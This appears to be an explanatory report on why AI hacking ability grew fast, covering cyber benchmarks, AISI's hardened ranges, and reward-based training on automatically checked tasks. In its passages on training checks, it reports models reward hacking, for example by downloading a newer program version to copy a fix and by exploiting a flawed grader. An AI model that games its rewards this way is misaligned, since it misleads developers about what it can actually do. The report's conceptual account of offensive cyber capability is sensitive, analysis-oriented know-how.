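# Why AI cyber capability grew so fast: verifiability and its rival explanations

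## What has improved, and what an explanation must account for

Large language models are AI systems that learn to produce text and computer code from large collections of both. Since about 2024 they have become good at hacking, which here means finding flaws in software and networks and using them to attack or repair a system. In 2024 the best models could solve beginner exercises. By the end of 2026 they were finding flaws that had gone unnoticed for years in heavily tested programs, and two of them had taken over a simulated company network that British government testers had hardened against attack.

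The causes of this growth are less clear than the growth itself. A popular explanation is that a program can easily check whether a break-in worked, so a model can be trained by trial and error without a human marking each attempt. This may well be right, but there are other explanations, and several could be true at once.

### Terms, and a small example

Suppose a weather program stores ten temperature readings in a row in the computer's memory. A user types a number, and the program returns the reading at that place in the list. If the programmer forgot to check that the number is between one and ten, a user who types 12 gets whatever is stored two places past the end of the list. That is usually meaningless data, but it might occasionally be part of someone else's password.

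The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. *Vulnerability discovery* is finding that flaw, perhaps among a million lines of code. *Exploit development* is working out what to type so that the program reliably reveals private information, and the resulting method is an *exploit*. The repair is a single line that rejects any number outside the list.

An attacker who starts from nothing needs both abilities, but one can improve without the other. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore assesses them separately and reaches a different conclusion about each.

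Testers measure these skills in two main ways. A *capture-the-flag challenge* (CTF) is a security exercise in which a player must break into something to read a hidden string of characters, the flag. A *cyber range* is a simulated network on which a model must carry out an attack of many steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable models. Its ranges, built by experts, are chains of machines, services and vulnerabilities that start just after an attacker has got onto the network.

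Models acquire their skills in two stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict large amounts of text and code. In *post-training*, its developer trains it further with examples, feedback and rewards. Much of the disagreement about causes is over which stage produced the gains in cyber capability, and with what training material.

### The record of growth

The steepest rise comes from OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on CTF challenges in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model tuned for programming, scored 76% three months later, in November. According to Epoch AI, the CTF results that OpenAI publishes with its models count a challenge as solved if one attempt in a set of twelve succeeds, so scores of this kind are higher than a model would get with a single attempt.

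A test score also can't exceed 100%, so any one test is a poor measure of several years of growth. To avoid this limit, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) into one number, the Cyber-ECI, a variant of its general Epoch Capabilities Index.

The idea is familiar from school testing. A pupil's chance of getting a question right depends on how far the pupil's ability exceeds the question's difficulty. If enough pupils sit overlapping sets of questions, one can estimate all the abilities and all the difficulties together, although no pupil answered everything. In Epoch's general index the models are the pupils, and the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

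score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is larger for benchmarks that separate weak models from strong ones more sharply. Once every new model passes a benchmark, harder benchmarks do the work of telling the models apart.

Epoch drew a straight line through the cyber version of the index since early 2025 and measured how far each new model was from it. A model is "seven months ahead" if the line would reach its score seven months after the model appeared. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders in April 2026, was about 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 2 to 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. Because the two intervals overlap, it is less certain which model was further ahead than that both were ahead of the trend.

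Some of the early disagreement about Mythos Preview arose because people were discussing two different versions of the model. Several testers had used an early checkpoint, a saved state of the model from partway through its development, which was close to GPT-5.5. The April version was much stronger. The gain between the two came late in the development of a single model, which is a small clue about the causes of capability growth.

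The index leans heavily towards exploit development. ExploitBench gives a model a description of one of 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and grades its progress in sixteen steps. ExploitGym is similar but uses 898 flaws and gives credit only for complete success, which some of the flaws cannot yield. ExploitGym puts the usable share at 60–70%, so Epoch AI treated 65% as full marks and found that this choice hardly affected the results. The index is also rough because it combines scores from many laboratories with different rules, which allow one attempt per task on some benchmarks and eight or sixteen on others.

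Discovery has no comparable measurement, because no benchmark for finding flaws in source code is still hard enough to measure further improvement. Reports of serious vulnerabilities rose sharply in April and May 2026, but so did spending on the search for them. When Mythos Preview searched curl, a file-transfer library that people and AI tools had already examined many times, it found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes, reasonably, it seems, that earlier models were already very good at discovery and that the clear leap was in exploitation.

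#### Time horizons

Another way to measure growth is in human working time. Testers collect tasks, find out how long a skilled person needs for each, and have a model attempt them. The model succeeds less often as the tasks get longer, and testers fit a curve to this decline. The *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, devised the method for software engineering, and others soon applied it to hacking.

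*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) is an exploratory note that used five existing benchmarks, with tasks that would take an expert anywhere from half a second to 25 hours. A follow-up, *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), listed the first note's weaknesses, including that the models had only one attempt at each task. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a larger study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a private suite of tasks. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of them and relies on experts' guesses for the rest.

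| Estimate | Success rate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 50% | previous five years | about 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 50% | since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 50% | since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | earlier frontier models | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
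| METR's software tasks, as AISI calculates | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

The doubling times since 2024 agree fairly well, but the levels differ and should not be compared across studies. Peters put the best models of mid-2025 at 6 minutes. Lyptus put Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026, at about three hours. Together, those figures would mean a thirtyfold rise in less than a year, which neither study found. Differences in the tasks and in the allowances for the models must account for much of the gap.

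Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers cap the number that a model may use on a task. The cap greatly affects the results. When Lyptus raised it for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That increase equals about ten months of progress at a doubling time of 5.7 months. AISI keeps its cap at 2.5 million so that old and new models stay comparable, and acknowledges that this understates what the new ones can do.

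Its suite also has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Both models were well above the 4.7-month trend, but the tasks are too short to measure how far above.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data on 228 software tasks, finds that human working time predicts fairly well how hard a task is for AI, except that the relation bends for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes. If hacking tasks behave the same way, steadily rising ability could seem to speed up or slow down as it passes through that range. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 16 minutes in AISI's test, was in the middle of it. The acceleration in the table is probably real, since two independent groups see it, but its exact size deserves little weight.

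AI cyber capability kept growing after the spring. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On attacks that a model must complete from start to finish, Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average and Sol 27%. On a separate set of challenges involving real software and hardware, Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy ones, 30% on the medium ones and 39% on the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top difficulty class. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that human difficulty labels only loosely match what is difficult for a model. SecurityWeek reports that Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so ExploitBench too can no longer measure further improvement.

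### Zero Energy

AISI's earlier ranges were small and weakly defended, and their designers had built in a route for the attacker to find. In April 2026 Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of them, a 32-step attack on a corporate network called The Last Ones. In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated machine for administrators' work, protected internal traffic and automated security software on its computers. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review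 the design. Nobody deliberately added a way in. A model started on a machine connected to the network, without any login, and was told only to gain administrator control of the research section.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which no model had done in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through'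 the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

The tests had considerable limits. No security team was watching, so the runs did not test whether the models could avoid detection. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and one Windows protection was off because it did not work well inside the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks. A mistake in a router's settings let the models skip a stage of the attack by exposing internal services that should have been harder to reach. This mistake weakens any claim about how strong a network these models can beat, but it affects the comparison between models less, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same help and still failed.

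Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It did consider it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic standards, though defenders could probably detect such attacks. It told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to patch internet-facing systems within hours. It expects models that anyone can download to reach similar ability during 2027.

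OpenAI says a model can reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Constantin reports that AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at that level.

### Three things to explain

"Why did AI get good at hacking so fast?" combines three questions, and an answer to one may not answer the others.

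An explanation must account for *the lead over other fields*, that is, why hacking improved faster than some other kinds of skilled work. The lead, if there is one, is over work further from code, and its size is hard to state because the table has no comparable estimates for work such as diplomatic negotiation. Programming improved about as fast as hacking, if anything slightly faster. On AISI's figures, the time horizon for software engineering doubled every 4.2 months and the one for hacking every 4.7. Whatever explains the lead should therefore also explain the progress in programming, or else explain why hacking improved alongside it.

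An explanation must also account for *the acceleration*, and for why it came in 2024 rather than 2022. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months for the whole period since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Since the longer period includes the recent fast years, the doubling time before 2024 must have been longer than 9.8 months. AISI dates its own faster trend from late 2024, when developers released reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer.

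An explanation must also account for *the jump in exploit development* in spring 2026, when Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of an already steep trend. Anthropic's own tests also found that Mythos Preview could often turn a flaw into full control of a program, which the company's earlier models could rarely do. The jump is puzzling partly because there is no equally clear jump in vulnerability discovery.

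Some of the jump might be an effect of scoring. Suppose a model attempts a 32-step attack, as in The Last Ones, and has the same independent chance of getting through each step. At 90% per step, it completes the attack about 3% of the time (0.9³²). At 98%, it completes it 52% of the time, so a modest gain in reliability per step greatly raises the completion rate. This may partly explain the failure of GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy and the clean sweep of its successors. But scoring cannot fully explain the spring's gains, because Mythos Preview also improved greatly on ExploitBench and on AISI's older ranges as Epoch used them, both of which give credit for partial progress.

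The three questions need to be kept apart because a condition that never changed can help answer only one of them. A flag is a string of characters, and a computer could compare two strings as exactly in 2019 as in 2026. It could also tell whether a program had crashed. Suppose, for simplicity, that the speed of progress in a field is v × u. Here v is how easily a program can check success in that field, which stays fixed, and u is the effort developers put into training on such tasks, which changes from year to year. If hacking and a field where checking is harder receive the same effort in the same year, the whole difference in their speed of progress comes from v. But v is the same for hacking in 2022 and in 2026, so the whole difference between those years comes from u.

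In any formula, a quantity that stays constant cannot by itself produce a change. It can be necessary for the change, and it can make the change much larger, but something else has to change too. Anyone who explains the acceleration or the spring jump by the ease of checking therefore also needs to identify what changed. It could be more computing power for training, more practice tasks, or models that had become good enough to succeed occasionally and so had some successes to learn from.

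Five explanations are in play.

- *Verifiability*, meaning how quickly, cheaply and reliably success at a task can be checked, above all by a program, lets developers train models on hacking by rewarding the attempts that work.
- Public code and vulnerability reports gave models a large written record of flaws, exploits and repairs to learn from in pretraining.
- Skills from ordinary programming and debugging carry over to security work, so that models became better hackers as a by-product of becoming better programmers.
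- Commercial demand for coding tools gave AI companies the motive and the money to push hard on exactly those skills.
- Defenders' spending on AI bug finding paid for far more searching, which can raise the number of flaws that models find even if the models themselves have not improved.

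## Verifiability: learning from automatic checks of success

Some tasks are much harder to do than to check. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, discusses this gap in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His proposed "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He also expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

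People can make solutions easier to check by preparing in advance. Reading a program to see whether it is correct is tedious, but once someone has written good test cases, a computer can check any number of programs quickly. Security exercises depend on the same kind of preparation. Whoever creates a CTF challenge hides the flag beforehand, so they already know the answer.

Wei breaks verifiability down into five conditions. Solutions must have an *objective truth*, so that everyone agrees on which ones are good. Checking must be *fast*, taking only seconds, and *scalable*, so that many checks can run at once. It must also have *low noise*, so that the score closely tracks the quality of the solution. And the reward should be *continuous*, so that it ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. How well hacking meets these conditions depends on what the hacker is trying to achieve.

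| Condition | Crashing a program | Capturing a flag | Intruding without being noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes: the program stopped or it didn't | Yes: the strings match or they don't | Partly: it depends on who was watching |
| Fast | Seconds | Seconds | Slow: defenders may find an intruder weeks later |
| Scalable | Yes: many copies can run at once | Yes, on simulated machines | Poor: each attempt needs realistic defenders |
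| Low noise | Fair: an unrelated flaw may cause the crash | Good, unless there is a shortcut to the flag | Poor: silence may mean a skilled intruder or a careless defender |
| Continuous reward | No | No | Possible, for instance by counting alarms |

A captured flag is the easiest kind of success to check automatically, and stealth is the hardest. On Zero Energy, for example, AISI could score administrator control but not stealth, because no security team was watching. A developer could use automated alarms instead of a security team and count how many go off. The model would then learn to avoid those alarms, which may or may not help it evade human defenders.

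A crash or a flag shows only whether a single attempt passed or failed. Wei points out that averaging many such results gives a graded score, which makes the lack of a continuous reward less of a problem.

His evidence for the law is mostly that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all of these are easy to check. But he also says that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore have few such benchmarks on which they could have observed slow progress, so benchmark results are little help in comparing progress on the two kinds of task. The way the training works is a better argument for the law.

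### From a score to a skill

The training method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, the name comes from the training recipe for Tülu 3, a family of open models, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular. RLVR repeats five steps.

1. The model receives a task in an *environment*, a sandbox with tools and a scoring program. The task might be to read a file that only the machine's administrator may open.
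2. The model attempts the task several times from the same starting point. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The scoring program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the model obtained the contents of the file and 0 if it did not.
4. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group.
5. The software adjusts the model so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

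In a simple form, the comparison and the adjustment are

A_i = r_i − r̄

change in θ = η × (1/G) × Σ A_i × ∇ log π(y_i | x)

Here x is the task, G is the number of attempts in the group, and y_i is everything the model wrote in attempt i. The reward for that attempt is r_i, and r̄ is the group's average reward. The difference A_i is the attempt's *advantage*. The parameters θ are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and π(y_i | x) is the probability that the model produces attempt y_i given task x. The term ∇ log π(y_i | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that attempt more likely. Σ sums over all the attempts, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

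If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. The software pushes the model towards each successful attempt and, a third as strongly, away from each failure.

The widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives rare successes more weight. A single success among 16 attempts has an advantage of about 0.9 without the division and nearly 4 with it. Gupta and Joshi also describe a variant that omits the division.

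All the words in an attempt usually share one advantage. If the model ran fifty pointless commands before the one that worked, the pointless ones get the same push as the useful one. Pointless commands also turn up in failed attempts, so the pushes on them roughly cancel, but only over many attempts. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes updates that each used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts per task, or about 25,000 attempts. A human expert who needed ten minutes to mark each attempt would spend more than 4,000 hours on one update, which is why Wei's conditions include speed and scale.

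### Why some skill must come first

If every attempt in a group fails, the average reward and every advantage are 0, so the model does not change. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this kind of training, describes a run in which the model could not do the task and its reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps in a row.

How often a group is wasted in this way depends on how good the model already is. If the model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, all 16 attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^16. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time fails all 16 with probability 0.999^16, or about 98.4%, so about 1.6% of its groups contain at least one success. A model that succeeds 10% of the time fails all 16 with probability 0.9^16, or about 18.5%, so about 81% of its groups contain at least one. With the same tasks and the same check, the better model has a success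 to learn from about fifty times as often.

Groups in which every attempt succeeds are also useless, because every reward again equals the average. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the share of useful groups as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's success rate and G is the group size. This share is highest when the model succeeds half the time. For groups of 16, it falls to about 15% at a success rate of 99%. Developers therefore need a steady supply of new tasks that are neither hopeless nor easy for the model at its current skill level.

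When a model never succeeds at a task, adding easier tasks can help it learn. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small model to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to one of its tips. The model never solved the version with ten branches of ten points each, even with three methods that had features meant to help when successes are rare. Mixing in an equal number of puzzles with five branches of five points enabled it to solve the hard version. The choice of easier puzzle mattered, because a model given puzzles with only two branches learned to explore two branches and then answer, which is little use in a network with ten.

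The other common remedy is imitation, in which the developer trains the model on worked examples before RLVR begins. These are often transcripts of a stronger model solving similar tasks. In either case, the check is of little use until the model has some skill.

This helps explain why hacking accelerated when it did. A computer could compare two strings in 2019, but a language model of that time would hardly ever have captured a flag, so almost every attempt would have scored zero. Once models began to succeed in a few percent of attempts, the same check became informative, and each improvement made more groups of attempts useful for training. Progress of this kind would look slow for years and then fast. The timing fits fairly well, since AISI dates its faster trend from the arrival of reasoning models, and Gupta and Joshi report that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

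But something else has to provide the first few percent. The obvious candidates are two of the rival explanations: what models read in pretraining and what they learn from ordinary programming. Verifiability seems to me to multiply existing skill rather than create it.

### When a crash is too weak a reward

The check also has to reward the right thing. David Brumley, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chief AI and science officer of the security company Bugcrowd, argues in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (2026) that a crash alone is too weak a reward. A crash does prove that something is wrong with the program, which is useful because models readily claim successes they have not had.

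Real programs usually contain several flaws. If every crash earns the same reward, a model can keep collecting it by rediscovering the easiest flaw and never learn to look for the others. Inputs that look different may also crash the program through the same flaw, so counting crashes overstates what the model has found. Brumley reports that even in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, half of the hand-made programs contained flaws that their makers did not know about.

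A crash also shows only that a flaw exists. An attacker usually wants to read private data or take control, which can be far harder. Brumley reports that on ExploitBench, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi triggered roughly half of the 41 flaws and gained full control through none, while Mythos triggered 39 and gained full control through 30. If the benchmark had counted only triggered flaws, Mythos would have seemed about twice as good as the other two.

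For discovery, Brumley's answer is to have the model audit a whole program. The model may submit any number of crashing inputs and isn't told how many flaws there are. The scoring program runs each input and groups the crashes by the functions that were running at the time, so that each flaw counts once. It then multiplies recall, the share of the known flaws that the model found, by precision, the share of its submissions that were valid. Suppose a program has six known flaws, and a model submits four inputs, three of which expose different flaws. Its recall is 1/2 and its precision is 3/4, so it scores 0.375. A model that submits the same easy crash four times has a recall of 1/6, so it cannot score more than 0.17. If a model finds a real flaw that was not on the list of known flaws, that flaw is added to the list.

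In exploit development, attempts can be scored on a ladder of steps, like the sixteen in ExploitBench, each of which a program can check. Such graded rewards also ease the cold start. Suppose none of 16 attempts gains full control, but four manage to read and write the program's memory, which earns half a point on the ladder. The average score is 0.125, so those four attempts have an advantage of +0.375. With a pass-or-fail reward, all 16 would score zero and none would have an advantage. *RLVP* (2026) applies the same idea to software repair, with a bonus for running the tests and a penalty for destructive commands, and *Mastermind* (2026) uses intermediate milestones in reproducing real vulnerabilities.

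Two of the methods that failed for Prakash and Buvanesh also scored intermediate steps, but they did so by estimating whether a step made eventual success more likely, and the model never succeeded. When a program can check a step directly, the score doesn't depend on the model ever completing the whole task.

Xiaomi handled the problem of several flaws differently. In *MiMo-V2.6*'s security tasks, a model has to reproduce a known vulnerability, and a crash counts only if the type of flaw and its place in the code match the original report. The comparison takes little compute and always gives the same result. OSS-Fuzz, a service that automatically tests open-source programs, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed cases. But this stricter check is fair only if the task description names the type of flaw and the function where the crash must occur, so the model gets less practice at discovery.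 Brumley objects to hints of this sort because they remove much of the search.

This choice doesn't arise in exploit development. The model is meant to start from a known flaw, so describing the flaw gives nothing away, and a program can check directly whether the model gained control. RLVR should therefore have helped exploit development more than discovery, which fits the jump of spring 2026. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because without a hard enough benchmark for discovery, a jump there could have gone unnoticed.

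Better environments are also a reason to doubt that the ease of checking is fixed. Sixteen-step ladders and matched crashes are recent inventions, and people are producing more of them. Brumley says his team has supplied some partner companies with up to 10,000 environments a month. He benefits if people believe that good environments matter, but supply on that scale suggests that some developers already do.

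### Experiments on security tasks

The largest AI companies publish little about how they train for security, so the clearest evidence comes from small open models. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, to turn an ordinary account on a Linux machine into full administrator access. They checked for success using a random secret in a file that only the administrator can read.

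They first had the model imitate 2,000 transcripts from a stronger model, then used RLVR with groups of eight attempts. The reward was +1 for administrator access and −1 otherwise, with a small bonus for quick successes and a small penalty for malformed commands. All the practice machines were computer-generated, and their passwords, file locations and other details differed from those in the test. The test ran each of twelve scenarios ten times, and a run succeeded if the model gained administrator access within 20 rounds. The model succeeded in 40.8% of runs before this training, 79.2% after imitation, and 93.3% after RLVR.

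All eight remaining failures were in one scenario, where the model succeeded in 2 of 10 runs. The researchers had deliberately left that scenario's type of weakness out of training. What the model had learned carried over to new examples of familiar weaknesses, but hardly at all to this unfamiliar one.

Two other projects also used imitation first and RLVR second. Xiaomi did so with a nine-billion-parameter model and about 1,000 of its vulnerability-reproduction tasks. In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) at Cisco trained small models to name the files that contain a vulnerability, given only its general category. The reward depended mainly on the overlap between the named files and the correct ones. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

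| Project and task | Original model | After imitation | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normann and colleagues: gaining administrator access | 40.8% | 79.2% | 93.3% |
| *MiMo-V2.6*, 9B model: reproducing a known vulnerability | 5.7 | 31.3 | 47.0 |
| Vijay and colleagues, 3B model: locating vulnerable files | near 0 | 0.198 | 0.223 |

RLVR helped every time, but imitation helped more. That doesn't necessarily count against verifiability, because in the experiment by Normann and colleagues the model imitated only transcripts of runs that an automatic check had marked successful. A more serious limitation is that the transcripts came from stronger models. A company training the world's strongest model has no stronger model to imitate, and these experiments can't show how much RLVR would improve its model.

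There is some evidence that training on one kind of task also helps with others. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) describes a model trained only on artificial code-breaking puzzles. On picoCTF, a public set of challenges that also covers web security and other subjects, the share it solved at least once in eight tries rose from 10% to 18%. Most of those challenges came with files the model could not handle well, which may have lowered its score.

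### Gains should follow the quality of the check

The verifiability explanation predicts that a model practising on the same tasks with the same computing budget will learn more when the scoring program is better. More public code, better programming skills, commercial demand and defenders' budgets could also make models better at hacking, but none of them explains why a better scoring program would help when data and spending are equal.

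Outside security, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) come close to a direct test in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and varied only how its solutions were checked. The model's score on separate problems rose from 0.487 before training to a peak of 0.900 when the check ran the tests, 0.871 when a large language model predicted whether the code would pass, and 0.704 when a small one did. Training with the large judge produced about 93% as much gain as running the tests, and training with the small judge about half as much. Each judge had only one training run, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap between the judges is wide.

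The same experiments show that a check can often be wrong without doing much harm. When Plesner and colleagues reversed all the scores in a randomly chosen 20% of groups, the average result stayed within one percentage point of normal, although the uncertainty allows for a larger loss. This is because the correctly scored groups outweigh the reversed ones. If 80% of the groups push the model the right way and 20% push it equally hard the wrong way, the net push is still 60% of what it would have been.

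The quality of a check must therefore be measured by something other than its error rate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) proposes the share of correct attempts that the check accepts minus the share of incorrect attempts that it accepts. If the difference is above zero, the check's mistakes mostly slow training down. If it is zero or below, extra computing power does not help. Suppose a model must trigger one particular flaw, but the check accepts any crash. If the check accepts every correct input but also 60% of the incorrect ones, the difference is only 0.4.

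A check's mistakes do more harm when a model can learn to cause them than when they are random. In an experiment with arithmetic tasks, Gupta and Joshi used a check that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound check. In another experiment, on mathematics problems, random errors in the check on 40% of the questions lowered accuracy by less than four points. Earning rewards without doing the task is called *reward hacking*, and it also happens outside artificial experiments. In Xiaomi's programming tasks, models asked to repair an old version of a program sometimes downloaded a newer version and copied the repair.

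The closest evidence in security is *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026), which trained models to judge whether code is vulnerable. Rewarding correct verdicts led to reward hacking, because a model can often guess which of two answers is right without knowing why. Rewarding a correct explanation of the flaw's cause worked better, but checking the explanation requires another language model as a judge, so it is slower and depends on how much the judge knows about security.

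If verifiability is a main cause of the growth in hacking ability, gains should be larger when a check separates success from failure more reliably and is harder to fool. Suppose two copies of one model practise on the same flaws at the same cost, but one is rewarded for any crash and the other for each confirmed step towards control. The second copy should become clearly the better hacker.

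## Public code and vulnerability reports in the training data

A model can learn by trial and error only if some of its early attempts succeed, and pretraining is the most likely reason they do. The public internet contains an unusually full record of how software breaks and how people fix it, so a model pretrained on it starts with some skill at both.

If the weather program with the missing check is open source, its programmer publishes the repair as a *patch*, which shows the old lines beside the new line that rejects numbers outside the list, often with a short note on the reason. In pretraining, a model will predict the new line better if it has learned what was wrong with the old ones. The patch already marks the old code as faulty, so nobody needs to label it, and a model trained on thousands of patches gets a lot of practice at detecting missing checks.

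### What is public, and how much

Most of the material is ordinary open-source code. GitHub, a code-hosting site, had 395 million public repositories in 2025, according to FAUN.dev. A repository contains a project's files and the history of changes to them. Most have little to do with security, but their histories include fixes for vulnerabilities, and researchers have collected some of these. CyberGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's cyber index, consists of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, each with a repaired version of the program for comparison. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts 6,968 examples in PrimeVul, a dataset for training models to detect flaws.

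*Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (CVE), the standard catalogue of publicly reported vulnerabilities, gives each one a number so that people can be sure they mean the same flaw. The CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024) lists 321 records for 1999, 6,457 for 2016 and 28,961 for 2023. The catalogue gained about 176,000 records between the start of 2016 and September 2024. The monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* add up to about 47,800 for 2025 and 109,300 for 2026 up to 5 December.

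The number of vulnerability records can grow faster than the number of flaws or the amount of material to learn from. The Linux project began numbering its own flaws in February 2024 and soon added records for thousands of old bug fixes. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) attributes almost all of the records above forecast in the first four months of 2026 to two organisations. Records can also contain very little detail. In 1999 they held only a number, a brief description and a link, though newer ones can also name the affected versions and the type of flaw. The American standards agency NIST once aimed to add details such as severity scores to every record, but there are now so many that it prioritises them by risk.

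Exploits and worked solutions are scarcer but contain more detail. The public collection DefiHackLabs reproduces past thefts from blockchain programs as scripts that anyone can run. Xiao, Killian and colleagues drew 405 cases from it for a benchmark. Players of CTF challenges often publish *write-ups*, which explain how they found the flag. Zhuo and colleagues collected write-ups from the website CTFtime and removed those that were very short, had no identifiable flag, or came from competitions used in their tests. That left 6,188 write-ups of 4,610 challenges, from 543 competitions between 2017 and 2025.

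AI companies don't publish their training data, so it is unknown how much of this material any leading model was trained on. They are unlikely to have left much of it out by accident.

### Recall, flaw types and worked solutions

A model could learn three things from this material. It could remember a specific flaw and how to exploit it. It could learn the types of mistake programmers keep making, and so recognise new instances. Or it could learn how an expert works through a problem, including what to try next when something fails.

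The best example of *recall* is a simulation of the 2017 break-in at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, where attackers used a published flaw that the company hadn't patched. Anthropic reported in mid-2025 that six models had attempted this simulation and nine other networks, and that none had completed an attack without Incalmo, a toolkit that carries out the technical steps for the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later stole all the simulated personal data using only a command line and standard tools.

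In its comparison of the runs, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 recognised the software on the target's web server, named a 2017 flaw in it and wrote a working exploit. *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model did this "without needing to look it up or iterate on it". The model did not have to discover anything, because the flaw was famous and exploits for it had been public for years.

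Still, recall did not ensure success. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and without the toolkit it made no meaningful progress on 5 of the 9 networks in the newer test. It's also unclear when the model learned about the flaw. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) says the company had worked on this model's security skills, so post-training may have supplied some of the knowledge or made it easier to use.

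Knowledge of *flaw types* is more widely useful, because programmers make the same kinds of mistakes in different programs. A model that has seen many examples of a mistake can recognise it in a program it has never seen. MITRE, the non-profit that started the CVE catalogue, also maintains a list of weakness types and links CVE records to them. The top 25 types on its 2025 list had 28,336 such links, an average of more than 1,100 per type.

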